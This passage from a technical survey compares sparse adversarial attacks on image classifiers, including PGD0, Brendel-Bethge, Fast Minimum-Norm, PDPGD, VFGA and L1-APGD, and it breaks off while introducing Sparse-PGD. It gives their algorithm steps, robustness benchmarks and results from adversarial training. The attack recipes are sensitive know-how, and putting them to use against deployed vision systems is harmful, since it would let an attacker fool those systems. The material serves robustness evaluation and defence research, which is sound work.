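Croce and Hein tested PGD₀ on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 20 iterations and 10 random restarts. They ran it separately for ten budgets up to 20 pixels. On MNIST, it was the strongest attack in the comparison at every tested budget of 4 pixels or more. On CIFAR-10, it beat SparseFool and came close to CornerSearch, the gradient-free random search from the same paper.

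PGD₀ did worse on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. With a budget of 100 pixels, it succeeded on 39.3% of images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch. These rates come from only 89 images, so the gap between PGD₀ and SparseFool is nine images. PGD₀ may have done worse because it had to choose from 50,176 pixels instead of about a thousand, while still following a single gradient at a time.

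The main advantage of PGD₀ was its speed:

| Seconds per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀, one budget | 0.06 | 0.19 | 13 |
| SparseFool | 2.5 | 1.0 | 17 |
| CornerSearch | 9.8 | 3.6 | 953 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 300 | 283 | – |

The comparison favours PGD₀ when the tester needs only one budget. Running PGD₀ at ten budgets takes about 1.9 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 130 seconds on Restricted ImageNet. A single run of SparseFool covers all ten and would be faster on both datasets.

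### Limiting the change to each pixel

The projection can also limit the change to each value to at most ε, which makes the changed pixels less conspicuous. It clips each value to the range from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε), and the rest of the derivation stays the same.

But a uniform limit is still visible in smooth areas such as sky. Croce and Hein therefore introduced the σ-map, which sets a separate limit for each value according to how much the image varies nearby. For each colour channel, they compute the standard deviation over the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, and do the same vertically. The map's value σ is the square root of the smaller result. A changed pixel must have the form

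$$(1 + \lambda_i \sigma_{ij})\,x_{ij}, \qquad -\kappa \le \lambda_i \le \kappa,$$

where j is the colour channel and κ is a constant. If the standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.16, then σ = 0.3. With κ = 0.4, the value can change by up to 12%, so 0.5 can become anything from 0.44 to 0.56. In a uniform area, or along a perfectly horizontal or vertical edge, σ is 0 and the value can't change at all. All three channels share the same $\lambda_i$, which mainly changes the pixel's brightness and roughly preserves its colour.

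The projection remains exact because each pixel now has a single unknown, $\lambda_i$, and its squared distance to the proposed colour is quadratic in $\lambda_i$. For each pixel, the algorithm finds the $\lambda_i$ that minimises this distance, clips it to the permitted interval and computes the gain. It then keeps the k pixels with the largest gains.

With these limits, the gradient attack, called σ-PGD, was much stronger than the corresponding version of CornerSearch. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 100 pixels, robust accuracy was 27.6% under σ-PGD and 52.4% under CornerSearch. On MNIST with 50 pixels, the figures were 49.2% and 80.4%. The gradient probably helps more here because it predicts the effects of small changes better than those of large ones, and because a larger budget makes the exact choice of pixels less important. However, σ-PGD always uses its whole budget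 and sometimes changes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which makes its perturbations easier to see.

### Adversarial training with PGD₀

A fast attack makes it practical to train networks on sparse adversarial examples. Croce and Hein did this with a budget of 20 pixels, using 40 iterations of PGD₀ per image on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 99.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 88.4% to 82.3% on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on 500 images, with budgets of 15 pixels for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10.

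| Training | MNIST, PGD₀ | MNIST, CornerSearch | CIFAR-10, PGD₀ | CIFAR-10, CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.6 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Against L∞ | 60.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 10.8 |
| Against L2 | 34.0 | 55.4 | 25.4 | 13.8 |
| Against PGD₀ | 74.6 | 39.8 | 54.8 | 46.0 |

The L∞-trained MNIST network is the Madry model that EAD had attacked two years earlier. PGD₀ leaves 60% of its predictions unchanged, although CornerSearch causes an error on every image by changing at most 15 pixels. This looks like gradient masking, and it shows that PGD₀ can be misleading when it is the only test.

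Training against PGD₀ gives a similar false impression on MNIST, where the trained network keeps 74.6% accuracy under PGD₀ but only 39.8% under CornerSearch. When each network is evaluated on the stronger of the two attacks against it, the PGD₀-trained network beats the L2-trained one by less than six points. The improvement appears much larger on CIFAR-10, with 46.0% robust accuracy compared with 13.8% for the next-best of these networks.

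Stronger attacks later erased most of that improvement. Zhong and Liu used Croce and Hein's settings to train two CIFAR-10 networks against PGD₀, one with ordinary adversarial training and one with TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. With a budget of 20 pixels, the networks kept 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy under PGD₀, but only 2.4% and 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack. The ten networks in the same test trained against L∞, L2 or L1 perturbations all did better under sparse-AutoAttack, and the two trained against L1 kept about 17%. The PGD₀-trained networks had learned to resist PGD₀'s search procedure, but nearly every image still had an adversarial example within the budget.

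## Minimum-norm attacks adapted to L0 (2019–2021)

PGD₀ needs a new run for every pixel budget, and the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks need one for every value of c, the weight on misclassification. Four attacks published between 2019 and 2021 look for the smallest perturbation without searching over budgets or values of c. Three of them were designed for several norms, and their L0 versions replace only the part of the algorithm that depends on the norm. How well these L0 versions work depends on how hard that part becomes when the norm is a count.

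### Brendel–Bethge: following the boundary

Most attacks start at the original image and move until the label changes. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from an image that the network already misclassifies and move back towards the original along the boundary. They took the idea from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), whose Boundary Attack sees only the model's final decisions, and added gradients to find the boundary's direction. The attack has five steps:

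1. Among the dataset images that the network assigns to another class, choose the one closest to the original x in L2 distance.
2. Search the line between the two images, halving the interval up to ten times, for a point x̃ near the boundary.
3. Compute the margin m(x̃) and its gradient b, which is perpendicular to the boundary.
4. Find the step s that solves
$$\min_s \|\tilde{x}+s-x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top s = -m(\tilde{x}), \quad \tilde{x}+s \in [0,1]^d, \quad \|s\|_2^2 \le r.$$
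5. Take the step and return to step 3.

(The published formula omits the minus sign, so its step would lead away from the boundary.) SparseFool uses a similar plane but can jump to a distant part of it. In this attack, the limit r, called a trust region, keeps each step short enough for the plane to remain accurate. The attack needs no weight c because the first constraint keeps the image on the boundary.

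For L0, the solver in step 4 has to restore as many features as possible to their original values while staying within the limit r and keeping the image on the plane. If feature i currently differs from the original by $v_i$, restoring it uses up $v_i^2$ of the limit and shifts the estimated margin by $-b_i v_i$. Brendel and colleagues derived a specialized algorithm for each norm because they found general-purpose solvers too slow and numerically unstable.

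They tested the L0 version on 1,000 images per network and reported medians as fractions of all features. The table converts some of these into counts.

| Network | JSMA | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|
| Madry model, MNIST | 179 | 56 |
| Distilled network, MNIST | 65 | 6 |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 107 | 7 |
| Logit pairing, ImageNet at 64×64 | 80 | 3 |

These improvements are large, but the only other L0 attack in the comparison, SparseFool, was a weak baseline that failed on more than half of the images for every network. The median of 56 pixels on the Madry model is also far from the minimum, since Croce and Hein's CornerSearch fooled the model on every image they tried by changing at most 15 pixels.

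Under L1, EAD's medians were 1.1 to 5 times as large as those of the Brendel–Bethge attack. In *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau (2021) found a smaller difference in the opposite direction. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, EAD's average L1 norms were 5.63 and 7.79, against 6.53 and 8.78 for Brendel–Bethge. Matyasko and Chau set EAD's L1 weight β to 0.05 instead of 0.01, which may explain part of the discrepancy between the two sets of results.

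The starting image can affect both whether the attack succeeds and how many features it changes. When Cinà and colleagues ran the L0 version on a robust CIFAR-10 network without supplying a misclassified starting image, it succeeded on only 14.7% of the images because it often failed to find a starting point. With starting images from the dataset, it succeeded on all of them. On one MNIST network, however, using starting images from the dataset raised the median number of changed features from 18 to 89. The attack refines its solution along the part of the decision boundary it first reaches, and a sparser solution may lie on another part.

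### Fast Minimum-Norm: adjusting the budget

Pintor and colleagues introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) in 2021. It works like projected gradient descent, except that the budget ε changes after every iteration. An earlier L2 attack, DDN, had already used this idea by shrinking the permitted radius after a success and enlarging it after a failure. For L0, the budget is a whole number of features, and the update is

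$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min\big(\varepsilon - 1,\; \lfloor(1-\gamma)\varepsilon\rfloor,\; \varepsilon_{\text{best}}\big) & \text{after a success,} \\ \max\big(\varepsilon + 1,\; \lfloor(1+\gamma)\varepsilon\rfloor\big) & \text{after a failure,} \end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{best}}$ is the smallest successful count so far and γ is a rate that falls during the run. With γ = 0.05, a budget of 200 becomes 190 after a success and 210 after a failure. A budget of 10 becomes 9 or 11, because rounding alone would sometimes leave it unchanged.

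The attack then takes a gradient step of fixed L2 length to lower the margin, keeps the ε largest changes, sets the rest to zero and clips the result to the valid range. Unlike the exact projection in PGD₀, this form of hard thresholding does not account for how far each feature can change.

The moving budget partly relieves the locking that affects PGD₀. Suppose the attack succeeds with 10 features. The budget falls to 9, and the projection drops the feature with the smallest change. If the original label returns, the budget goes back to 10, and the next gradient step adds the feature with the largest new proposed change, which may not be the one just dropped. The attack therefore tests some of the supports near the minimum, although features with large changes tend to stay.

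This scheme carries over easily from L2 to L0 because the budget update needs only the predicted label and the current size of the perturbation, so it works even though the L0 count has no useful gradient and the permitted set isn't convex. Only the projection changes, and selecting the largest entries is fast even for a large image.

The Brendel–Bethge attack, by contrast, must solve a constrained problem at every step, with the norm as the objective. Brendel and colleagues wrote that this has "little impact on the runtime", but they reported no L0 results for full-size ImageNet images. Cinà and colleagues found that, with about 2,000 passes through the network for each attack, Brendel–Bethge took about 4 times as long as FMN on an MNIST network, 8 times as long on a CIFAR-10 network and over 300 times as long on an ImageNet network. Since the number of passes was the same, the extra time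 must come from work outside the network. Brendel's code, posted in October 2019 as *BrendelBethge attacks*, uses Numba, which compiles Python code, so the inner solver probably runs on the CPU rather than the GPU.

The starting image adds to the difficulty because it differs from the original in nearly every feature. If each difference is 0.1 and r = 1, one step can restore at most 100 features. Restoring them all would then take about 31 steps for a CIFAR-10 image and 1,500 for a 224×224 ImageNet image.

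The slower attack still gave sparser results, with a median of 7 features on the same ImageNet network, compared with 12 for FMN. Cinà and colleagues attribute FMN's weakness to its general design, which is not specially adapted to L0. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later method for tuning FMN's settings, covers L1, L2 and L∞ but not L0.

### Primal-dual proximal gradient descent: adjusting the weight

Matyasko and Chau kept the weighted objective of the Carlini–Wagner attack but changed the weight during the run instead of restarting for each value. Their attack, PDPGD, looks for a perturbation that minimizes

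$$\log\big(1+e^{m(x+\delta)}\big) + \lambda\|\delta\|_0.$$

The first term falls as the margin falls, and λ is the price of each changed feature. They describe the search as a game between two players, one choosing δ and the other choosing the weight. In each iteration:

1. Take a gradient step of size α on the first term, ignoring the L0 count.
2. Apply the proximal step for the chosen norm, which removes small changes.
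3. Clip the image to the valid range.
4. Lower λ if the label is still correct, which makes misclassification relatively more important, or raise λ if the attack has succeeded.

The weight is multiplied by a factor rather than changed by a fixed amount, so it stays positive. In the paper's formula, the second player's penalty is active when the attack has succeeded, which would move the weight in the wrong direction. The rule given here follows the paper's accompanying text instead.

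For L0, the proximal step is hard thresholding with a cutoff of $\sqrt{2\alpha\lambda}$. If repeated failures reduce λ to a quarter of its value, the cutoff halves, and smaller changes can survive. Matyasko and Chau also tried replacing the count with the sum of $|\delta_i|^{1/2}$, called the L½ penalty. Its proximal step solves

$$\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}(u-z)^2 + \alpha\lambda|u|^{1/2}$$

for each proposed change z. The solution is zero whenever |z| is below $\tfrac{3}{2}(\alpha\lambda)^{2/3}$. At the cutoff, the step shrinks a surviving change by a third, and it shrinks larger changes by less. The table compares the three penalties with αλ = 0.02.

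| Proposed change | After L1 step | After L½ step | After L0 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The L½ step thus removes small changes almost as decisively as hard thresholding but discards fewer medium-sized ones. Cinà and colleagues object that such relaxations don't set the lowest components exactly to zero. By the formula, the L½ step does set them to zero, although it still minimizes a different quantity from the number of nonzero components.

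For colour images, PDPGD restores a pixel to its original colour if its largest channel change is below the cutoff. The exact proximal step for the number of changed pixels instead compares the cutoff with the Euclidean length of the three channel changes, although Matyasko and Chau describe PDPGD's rule as that step. If each channel changes by 0.15, the length is 0.26, so with a cutoff of 0.2 the exact step would keep the change, whereas PDPGD undoes it. PDPGD therefore favours pixels with one strongly changed channel.

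Matyasko and Chau tested three networks on each of three datasets, with 1,000 images per dataset. PDPGD started from random noise and ran for 500 iterations. After the stated number of restarts, it refined the best result for another 500 iterations. The table gives the average number of changed pixels for some of the networks.

| Network | CornerSearch | Brendel–Bethge | PDPGD, fewer restarts | PDPGD, more restarts |
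|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 3.85 | 11.29 | 4.27 (10) | 3.82 (100) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.98 | 6.80 | 3.16 (10) | 2.86 (100) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 5.76 | 9.60 | 4.38 (10) | 3.99 (100) |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | – | 33.60 | 22.96 (1) | 19.21 (10) |

The comparison between PDPGD and Brendel–Bethge is uneven. Brendel–Bethge appears to minimize features rather than pixels, and Matyasko and Chau cut it from 1,000 iterations to 100 on Restricted ImageNet because it was slow. CornerSearch does minimize pixels, so it is the better baseline on the smaller images. PDPGD with 100 restarts beat it by about 30% on the two CIFAR-10 networks.

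Under L1, PDPGD had the lowest average norm on eight of the nine networks. Its largest gain was on the L∞-trained MNIST network, where it averaged 2.32 and EAD averaged 6.73. On the ninth, an L∞-trained Restricted ImageNet network, EAD averaged 40.42 and PDPGD averaged 47.87.

Restarts account for most of the running time. On CIFAR-10, the L0 attack took 1.3 seconds per image with 10 restarts and 11.6 seconds with 100. A hundred restarts and the final refinement require 50,500 gradients per image, although Matyasko and Chau allowed EAD even more on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10,000 iterations for each of nine values of c. When Cinà and colleagues tested both PDPGD and FMN on a robust CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 iterations, PDPGD changed a median of 63 features and FMN changed 26. PDPGD's lead in the original paper may therefore depend on restarts and on tuning the learning rate for each network,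 though counting features instead of pixels could also have hurt PDPGD, which was designed for pixels.

### Voting Folded Gaussian Attack: trying random changes

The fourth attack has no norm to minimize and no budget to adjust. Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, change one feature at a time and stop when the label changes. Each iteration of their Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA) has four steps:

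1. Compute the gradient of the true class's probability.
2. Multiply each feature's gradient by its room to increase, and separately by its room to decrease. Choose the most promising feature in each direction.
3. Draw ten random changes for each of the two features and run all 20 candidate images through the network.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest probability for the true class, and bar its feature from further changes.

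Step 2 ranks features by gradient times room, which is optimal for a linear classifier under L0. Step 3 tests the choice on the real network instead of relying on the gradient over a long distance. Each random change is drawn from a "folded" Gaussian (the absolute value of a normally distributed number) with a standard deviation equal to the feature's room. About a third of the draws exceed the room and are clipped to the largest possible change. Ten draws therefore have about a 98% chance of including the largest change, along with several smaller ones.

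Césaire and colleagues counted changed features on all correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and on 6,000 ImageNet images. The cells give means and medians.

| Network | Brendel–Bethge | VFGA | SparseFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.3 / 8 | 17.0 / 11 | 36.5 / 9 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 44 / 37 | 198 / 64 | 348 / 168 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 39 / 25 | 78 / 43 | 216 / 164 |

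VFGA clearly beat SparseFool on ImageNet, but SparseFool had the lower median on CIFAR-10. VFGA's means are well above its medians, so some images required many more changes than most. This is a typical risk of greedy methods like VFGA, which can't undo a poor early choice. The problem was worse with random target classes, where VFGA changed an average of 641 features on the CIFAR-10 network, or a fifth of the image. Drawing 100 samples instead of ten reduced the average to 154, still more than the 89 that Sparse-RS changed with a budget of 30 pixels.

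The untargeted comparison with Sparse-RS is less informative because Césaire and colleagues gave Sparse-RS one budget for all images, large enough to break the most difficult one. Sparse-RS uses nearly its whole budget even on easy images, which made its average high. At small budgets, Sparse-RS broke more CIFAR-10 images than VFGA did.

VFGA's reported speed advantage over Brendel–Bethge is also overstated. On ResNet-18, Césaire and colleagues counted 99 passes for VFGA and 1,927 for Brendel–Bethge, a nearly twentyfold difference. But VFGA changed 17 features on average and tested 20 candidates for each, or at least 340 images, so their count can't include every candidate separately. Counting each candidate reduces the advantage to less than sixfold.

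Testing the candidates together saves time but uses more memory. A batch of 16 images becomes 320 candidates, which is why VFGA exceeded 40 GB on ImageNet networks in Cinà and colleagues' tests. They had to use smaller batches, and on one large network the attack then took 34 seconds per image, compared with 4 seconds for FMN.

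## Projected gradient descent in the L1 ball and the pixel box (2021)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works with a fixed perturbation budget, unlike the minimum-norm attacks of the previous section. Until 2021, the published L1 versions of PGD were weaker than the best minimum-norm attacks, even though PGD should do well under an L1 limit ε because the permitted perturbations form a convex set. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduced one of these versions, SLIDE (sparse L1 descent). *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) traced much of the weakness to how these attacks handled the valid pixel range. A permitted perturbation must lie in the L1 ball, meaning its L1 norm is at most ε, and must also keep the image within the box of valid pixel values. The earlier attacks enforced these limits one after the other.

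The box matters more under L1 than under other norms because L1 budgets are large. The usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. An L1 budget of 12 alone would let an attack change one pixel value by 12, but the box limits each change to at most 1.

### One projection instead of two

Suppose two grey pixels each have the value 0.5, so each can rise by at most 0.5. The L1 budget is 0.8, and a gradient step gives the changes (1.5, 0.6).

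Projection onto the L1 ball is soft thresholding, with the threshold chosen so that the total change equals ε. Here the threshold is 0.7, which gives (0.8, 0). Clipping then lowers the first change to 0.5 and leaves 0.3 of the budget unused. Clipping first and projecting second uses the whole budget but still misses the nearest permitted point:

| Method | Result | Total change | Squared distance to the proposal |
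|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the ball, then clip | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.36 |
| Clip, then project onto the ball | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Exact projection | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.8 | 1.09 |

More iterations don't recover the lost 0.3. If the gradient stays the same, the next proposal from (0.5, 0) is (2.0, 0.6), the threshold rises to 1.2, and the attack returns to (0.5, 0). On a linear classifier with weights in this ratio, the best permitted perturbation is (0.5, 0.3), and an attack using the exact projection reaches it in one step and stays there.

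Let $v_i$ be the proposed change to feature i, measured from the original image, and $u_i$ the feature's room in that direction. Both the exact projection and the ball-then-clip method give changes of size

$$|\delta_i| = \max\big(0,\; \min(|v_i| - \lambda,\; u_i)\big),$$

but they choose λ differently. The older method makes the total equal ε before clipping, while the exact projection makes it equal ε after clipping. Clipping can only reduce the total, so the exact λ is never larger, and the exact projection never uses less of the budget. (EAD, the penalty-based alternative, also thresholds and then clips, but this causes no such loss because its threshold doesn't depend on a budget.)

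The exact projection finds λ as follows:

1. Clip the proposal to the box. If the total change is at most ε, stop.
2. For each feature, compute the value of λ at which its change starts to fall below its limit, $|v_i| - u_i$, and the value at which it reaches zero, $|v_i|$.
3. Sort these 2d values.
4. Raise λ from zero through the sorted list and track the total change. Between neighbouring values, the total falls at a rate equal to the number of features that are neither at zero nor at their limit.
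5. When the total passes ε, solve for λ within that interval.

In the example, the first pixel's values are 1.0 and 1.5, and the second pixel's are 0.1 and 0.6. The total stays at 1.0 until λ = 0.1, then falls at a rate of 1, reaching 0.8 at λ = 0.3.

Sorting takes most of the running time, which is proportional to d log d, as it is for common methods of projecting onto the L1 ball alone. After their paper was accepted, Croce and Hein learned that a 2019 paper had already derived the form of the solution but had not given an algorithm.

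In simulations of single steps on random images, when a step changed fewer than about 50 features, the older projection produced points far inside the L1 ball, while the exact projection produced points on its surface. SLIDE's steps change 31 features on CIFAR-10, so the older projection keeps it away from much of the permitted set.

In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) later capped the change to each feature in L1 attacks. Enforcing the cap by exact projection at every step gave an attack success rate up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping the finished perturbation. The gap should be smaller for ordinary L1 attacks, because this experiment used caps much tighter than the pixel range and clipped only once, at the end.

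### How many features the best step changes

PGD usually moves in the direction of steepest ascent, the permitted step that raises a linear approximation of the loss the most. If w is the gradient, the L1 version of this problem is

$$\max_\delta \; \sum_i w_i\delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon.$$

The sum can't exceed $\varepsilon \max_i |w_i|$, and the attack reaches this value by applying the whole budget to the feature with the largest absolute gradient. Steepest ascent in the L1 ball alone therefore changes one feature per step.

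The box constraint limits how far that feature can move, so changing it may use only part of the L1 budget. The best step then follows the same greedy rule as SparseFool's solver, moving features to their limits in decreasing order of gradient magnitude until the budget runs out.

The number of features in the best step depends on how much room each feature has to change. If pixel values are uniformly random, the average room is 0.5, so using up the budget takes about 2ε features. For ε = 12, Croce and Hein calculated an expected number of 24.7. Real images are not uniformly random, and an image of only black and white pixels would need 12, because every usable feature would have room to change by 1. Still, the calculation gives a reason to change many features at once, which earlier attacks had done only for speed.

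### SLIDE's fixed share and L1-APGD's changing one

Tramèr and Boneh had noticed that changing one feature per step is too slow. Their attack, SLIDE, changes every feature whose gradient magnitude is above a chosen percentile, by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. It skips features already at 0 or 1 that the step would push further out. On an undefended network, this raised the loss far more than one-feature steps did.

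The best percentile varies between networks. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE on 12 CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 100 iterations and varied the share of features changed per step from 0.1% to 10%. The default of 1% was best on eight networks, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. A poor choice can make a network look much more robust than it is. One network's measured robust accuracy was 14.2% at a share of 1% and 59.4% at 10%.

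L1-APGD, the attack they proposed, takes the same kind of step but adjusts the number of features and the step size during the run. APGD stands for "Auto-PGD", an earlier attack for L2 and L∞ that also sets its own step size. The L1 version works like this:

1. Start with steps that change 20% of the features (614 on CIFAR-10) and have a total size of ε.
2. After every 4% of the iterations, count the features changed in the best perturbation so far, meaning the one with the highest loss. The next steps change two thirds as many.
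3. If this number is at least 95% of the previous one, divide the step size by 1.5, but never go below ε/10.
4. Otherwise, reset the step size to ε and continue from the best perturbation.

Suppose ε = 12 and the best perturbation at the first check changes 450 features. The next steps change 300 features, about half the previous 614, so the step size stays at 12. If the best perturbation at the next check changes 441 features, the steps after it change 294. This is 98% of 300, so the step size falls to 8. The steps shrink when this number is stable because the attack has probably found which features to change and needs only to refine the changes. While the number is falling, the attack is still moving to sparser perturbations, which large steps explore faster. Towards the end of a run, the steps change roughly 2ε features on average, although no rule enforces this.

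The full version also starts with a larger radius, spending 30% of the iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, 30% in one of radius 2ε and the rest in the intended ball of radius ε. Each time the radius shrinks, it projects the result into the smaller ball. The larger balls help because the best perturbations tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the intended ball, which are hard to reach directly, but these points lie inside the larger balls.

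### Robust accuracy at ε = 12

Croce and Hein compared L1 attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each attack in the table ran for 100 iterations, except EAD, which ran for 100 iterations at each of nine values of its weight c. FAB is the fast adaptive boundary attack, a minimum-norm method that repeatedly projects onto an approximate decision boundary. The cells give robust accuracy in percent.

| Network's defence | SLIDE | EAD | FAB | Brendel–Bethge | L1-APGD |
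|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against L1 | 66.6 | 64.6 | 67.5 | 62.4 | 61.3 |
| Training against L1, L2 and L∞ | 53.2 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| Training against L2 | 35.1 | 40.3 | 39.9 | 36.8 | 30.2 |
| Training against L∞ | 14.2 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 33.3 | 44.9 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 41.4 |

L1-APGD was the strongest white-box attack on 11 of the 12 networks, and on six it led by more than four points. The exception uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so makes the gradients unreliable. A random search without gradients reduced that network's accuracy to 20.2%, much lower than any gradient attack did.

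SLIDE, an earlier fixed-budget attack, beat EAD on eight of the 12 networks with a ninth of the iterations. The exact projection improved SLIDE only slightly but helped L1-APGD much more, so it does not explain all of SLIDE's deficit. SLIDE's fixed sparsity and step size probably account for much of the rest.

With more computation, L1-APGD's lead over the Brendel–Bethge attack nearly disappeared. On the L2-trained network in the table, robust accuracy was 27.5% after ten restarts of Brendel–Bethge and 27.0% after ten runs of L1-APGD, five with each of two loss functions. On the L1-trained network, Brendel–Bethge was slightly stronger, lowering robust accuracy to 59.9%, compared with 60.3% for L1-APGD. L1-APGD's advantage is mainly speed. For 100 iterations on 1,000 images, it took 27 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 254 seconds on ImageNet, while Brendel–Bethge took 149 and 3,612 seconds.

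### An L1 version of AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of four attacks for L2 and L∞ that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein built an L1 version from these parts:

- L1-APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in five runs of 100 iterations.
- L1-APGD with a targeted loss based on a ratio of logit differences, also in five runs of 100. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so a network can't weaken its gradients just by producing large logits.
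- A targeted version of FAB, in nine runs of 100 iterations.
- Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Square Attack also needed the exact projection for L1. Its L2 and L∞ versions clip each candidate to the valid range, but clipping worked badly for L1. The L1 version enlarges each candidate perturbation threefold and then projects it onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the pixel box.

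At ε = 12, the ensemble matched or beat the combined results of five other attacks on eight of the 12 networks, with less than half their computation. On the other four, it was at most 0.7 points worse. Its results also contradicted some published claims. Measured L1 robust accuracy was 7.6% for one network reported at 59.6%, and 46.5% for another reported at 53.0%.

Later benchmarks have found L1 attacks that equal or surpass these. *AttackBench* gave each attack about 2,000 passes per image and scored it out of 100 on how close it came to the smallest perturbation found by any attack. On CIFAR-10, the primal-dual attack PDPGD scored 93.2, L1-APGD 90.9 and EAD 70. On ImageNet, PDPGD scored 97.3, L1-APGD 98 and EAD 90.7. L1-APGD took about three times as long as PDPGD, partly because a fixed-budget attack has to search over values of ε to find a minimum. A library version of L1-APGD that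 used five random starts instead of one scored only about 26 on CIFAR-10, because the restarts used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets.

Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks into ensembles and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 defended networks. Under L1, their ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on eight networks with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

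### Training against a fixed sparsity

Croce and Hein also trained CIFAR-10 networks on L1 adversarial examples. When they used ten steps of SLIDE with its default share of 1%, the network at first resisted both SLIDE and L1-APGD. After about 4,000 training iterations, its accuracy under L1-APGD dropped to nearly zero, though it still resisted SLIDE. Raising the share to 5% prevented the collapse but gave a final robust accuracy of only about 50%.

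A network trained with ten steps of L1-APGD had 60.3% accuracy under the L1 version of AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the next-best network in the test. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all have a similar sparsity, so a network trained on them learns to resist only perturbations of that sparsity. Tramèr and Boneh had seen the same kind of overfitting and avoided it by choosing the percentile at random for each attack and doubling the number of steps to 20.

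### A small L1 norm without few changes

L1-APGD limits the total size of the changes, and it can succeed even when it changes many features. Shirian and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with an L1 budget of 20 and a cap of 4/255 on the change to each feature. Using the whole budget under this cap requires changing at least 1,275 features. The cap reduced the success rate on a ResNet-50 only from 89.0% to 85.0%.

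On a vision transformer, the cap raised the success rate from 63.5% to 67.3%. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have failed to find some adversarial examples within its budget. SLIDE reached 71.1% on the same network without a cap, but L1-APGD beat it on the other five undefended networks in the study.

The comparison of norms by Duhme and colleagues also raises doubts about how sparse L1-APGD's perturbations are. They compared it with Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues developed in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) for norms that have no efficient projection. At each iteration, the attack finds the perturbation within the norm ball and the pixel box that maximizes a linear approximation of the loss, then moves part of the way towards it. Because the permitted set is convex,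 the attack stays inside it without projection.

Auto-Frank-Wolfe requires an exponent p above 1, so Duhme and colleagues used p = 1.01 as a substitute for L1. They tested nine architectures on four datasets and set each budget so that the attack reduced accuracy to a third of its original value. Measured by L0, L1-APGD's perturbations were less sparse than Auto-Frank-Wolfe's for most models, with or without adversarial training.

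They also used the Hoyer measure and the similar Gini index. Comparing the two attacks directly, they write that L1-APGD is sparser by these measures, but they describe it as less sparse in an earlier passage about the same plot. These measures can legitimately rank attacks differently from the L0 count, because only the L0 count gives tiny changes full weight.

Rounding may also favour Auto-Frank-Wolfe in the count. For features that don't reach their limits, the size of the change in its linear step is proportional to

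$$|w_i|^{1/(p-1)},$$

which is the 100th power of the gradient when p = 1.01. A feature whose gradient is 20% smaller than another's therefore changes by only 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, times as much. In exact arithmetic, nearly every feature would change, but 32-bit arithmetic usually loses such a small change when adding it to a pixel value.

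## Sparse-PGD: separate variables for position and size (2020–2024)

PGD₀ limits the number of changed pixels directly, but its support tends to lock because each projection resets the pixels outside it. Sparse-PGD addresses this by storing the positions and sizes of the changes separately:

$$\delta = m \odot p.$$

The mask m has one entry per pixel, which is 1 if the pixel changes and 0 if it doesn't. The magnitude p holds a proposed change for every channel of every pixel, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A pixel with a mask entry of 0 keeps its original colour, but p still stores its proposed change, which takes effect once the mask selects the pixel.

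For a fixed mask, finding good magnitudes is an ordinary attack problem with only the box constraint. The difficulty lies in choosing the mask.

### Forerunners: ADMM, SAPF and SAIF

One early approach used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into two easier ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, keep two copies of the perturbation, δ and v. The L0 count applies to δ and the classifier's loss to v, and a third variable s records how far the copies disagree. Each iteration has three steps:

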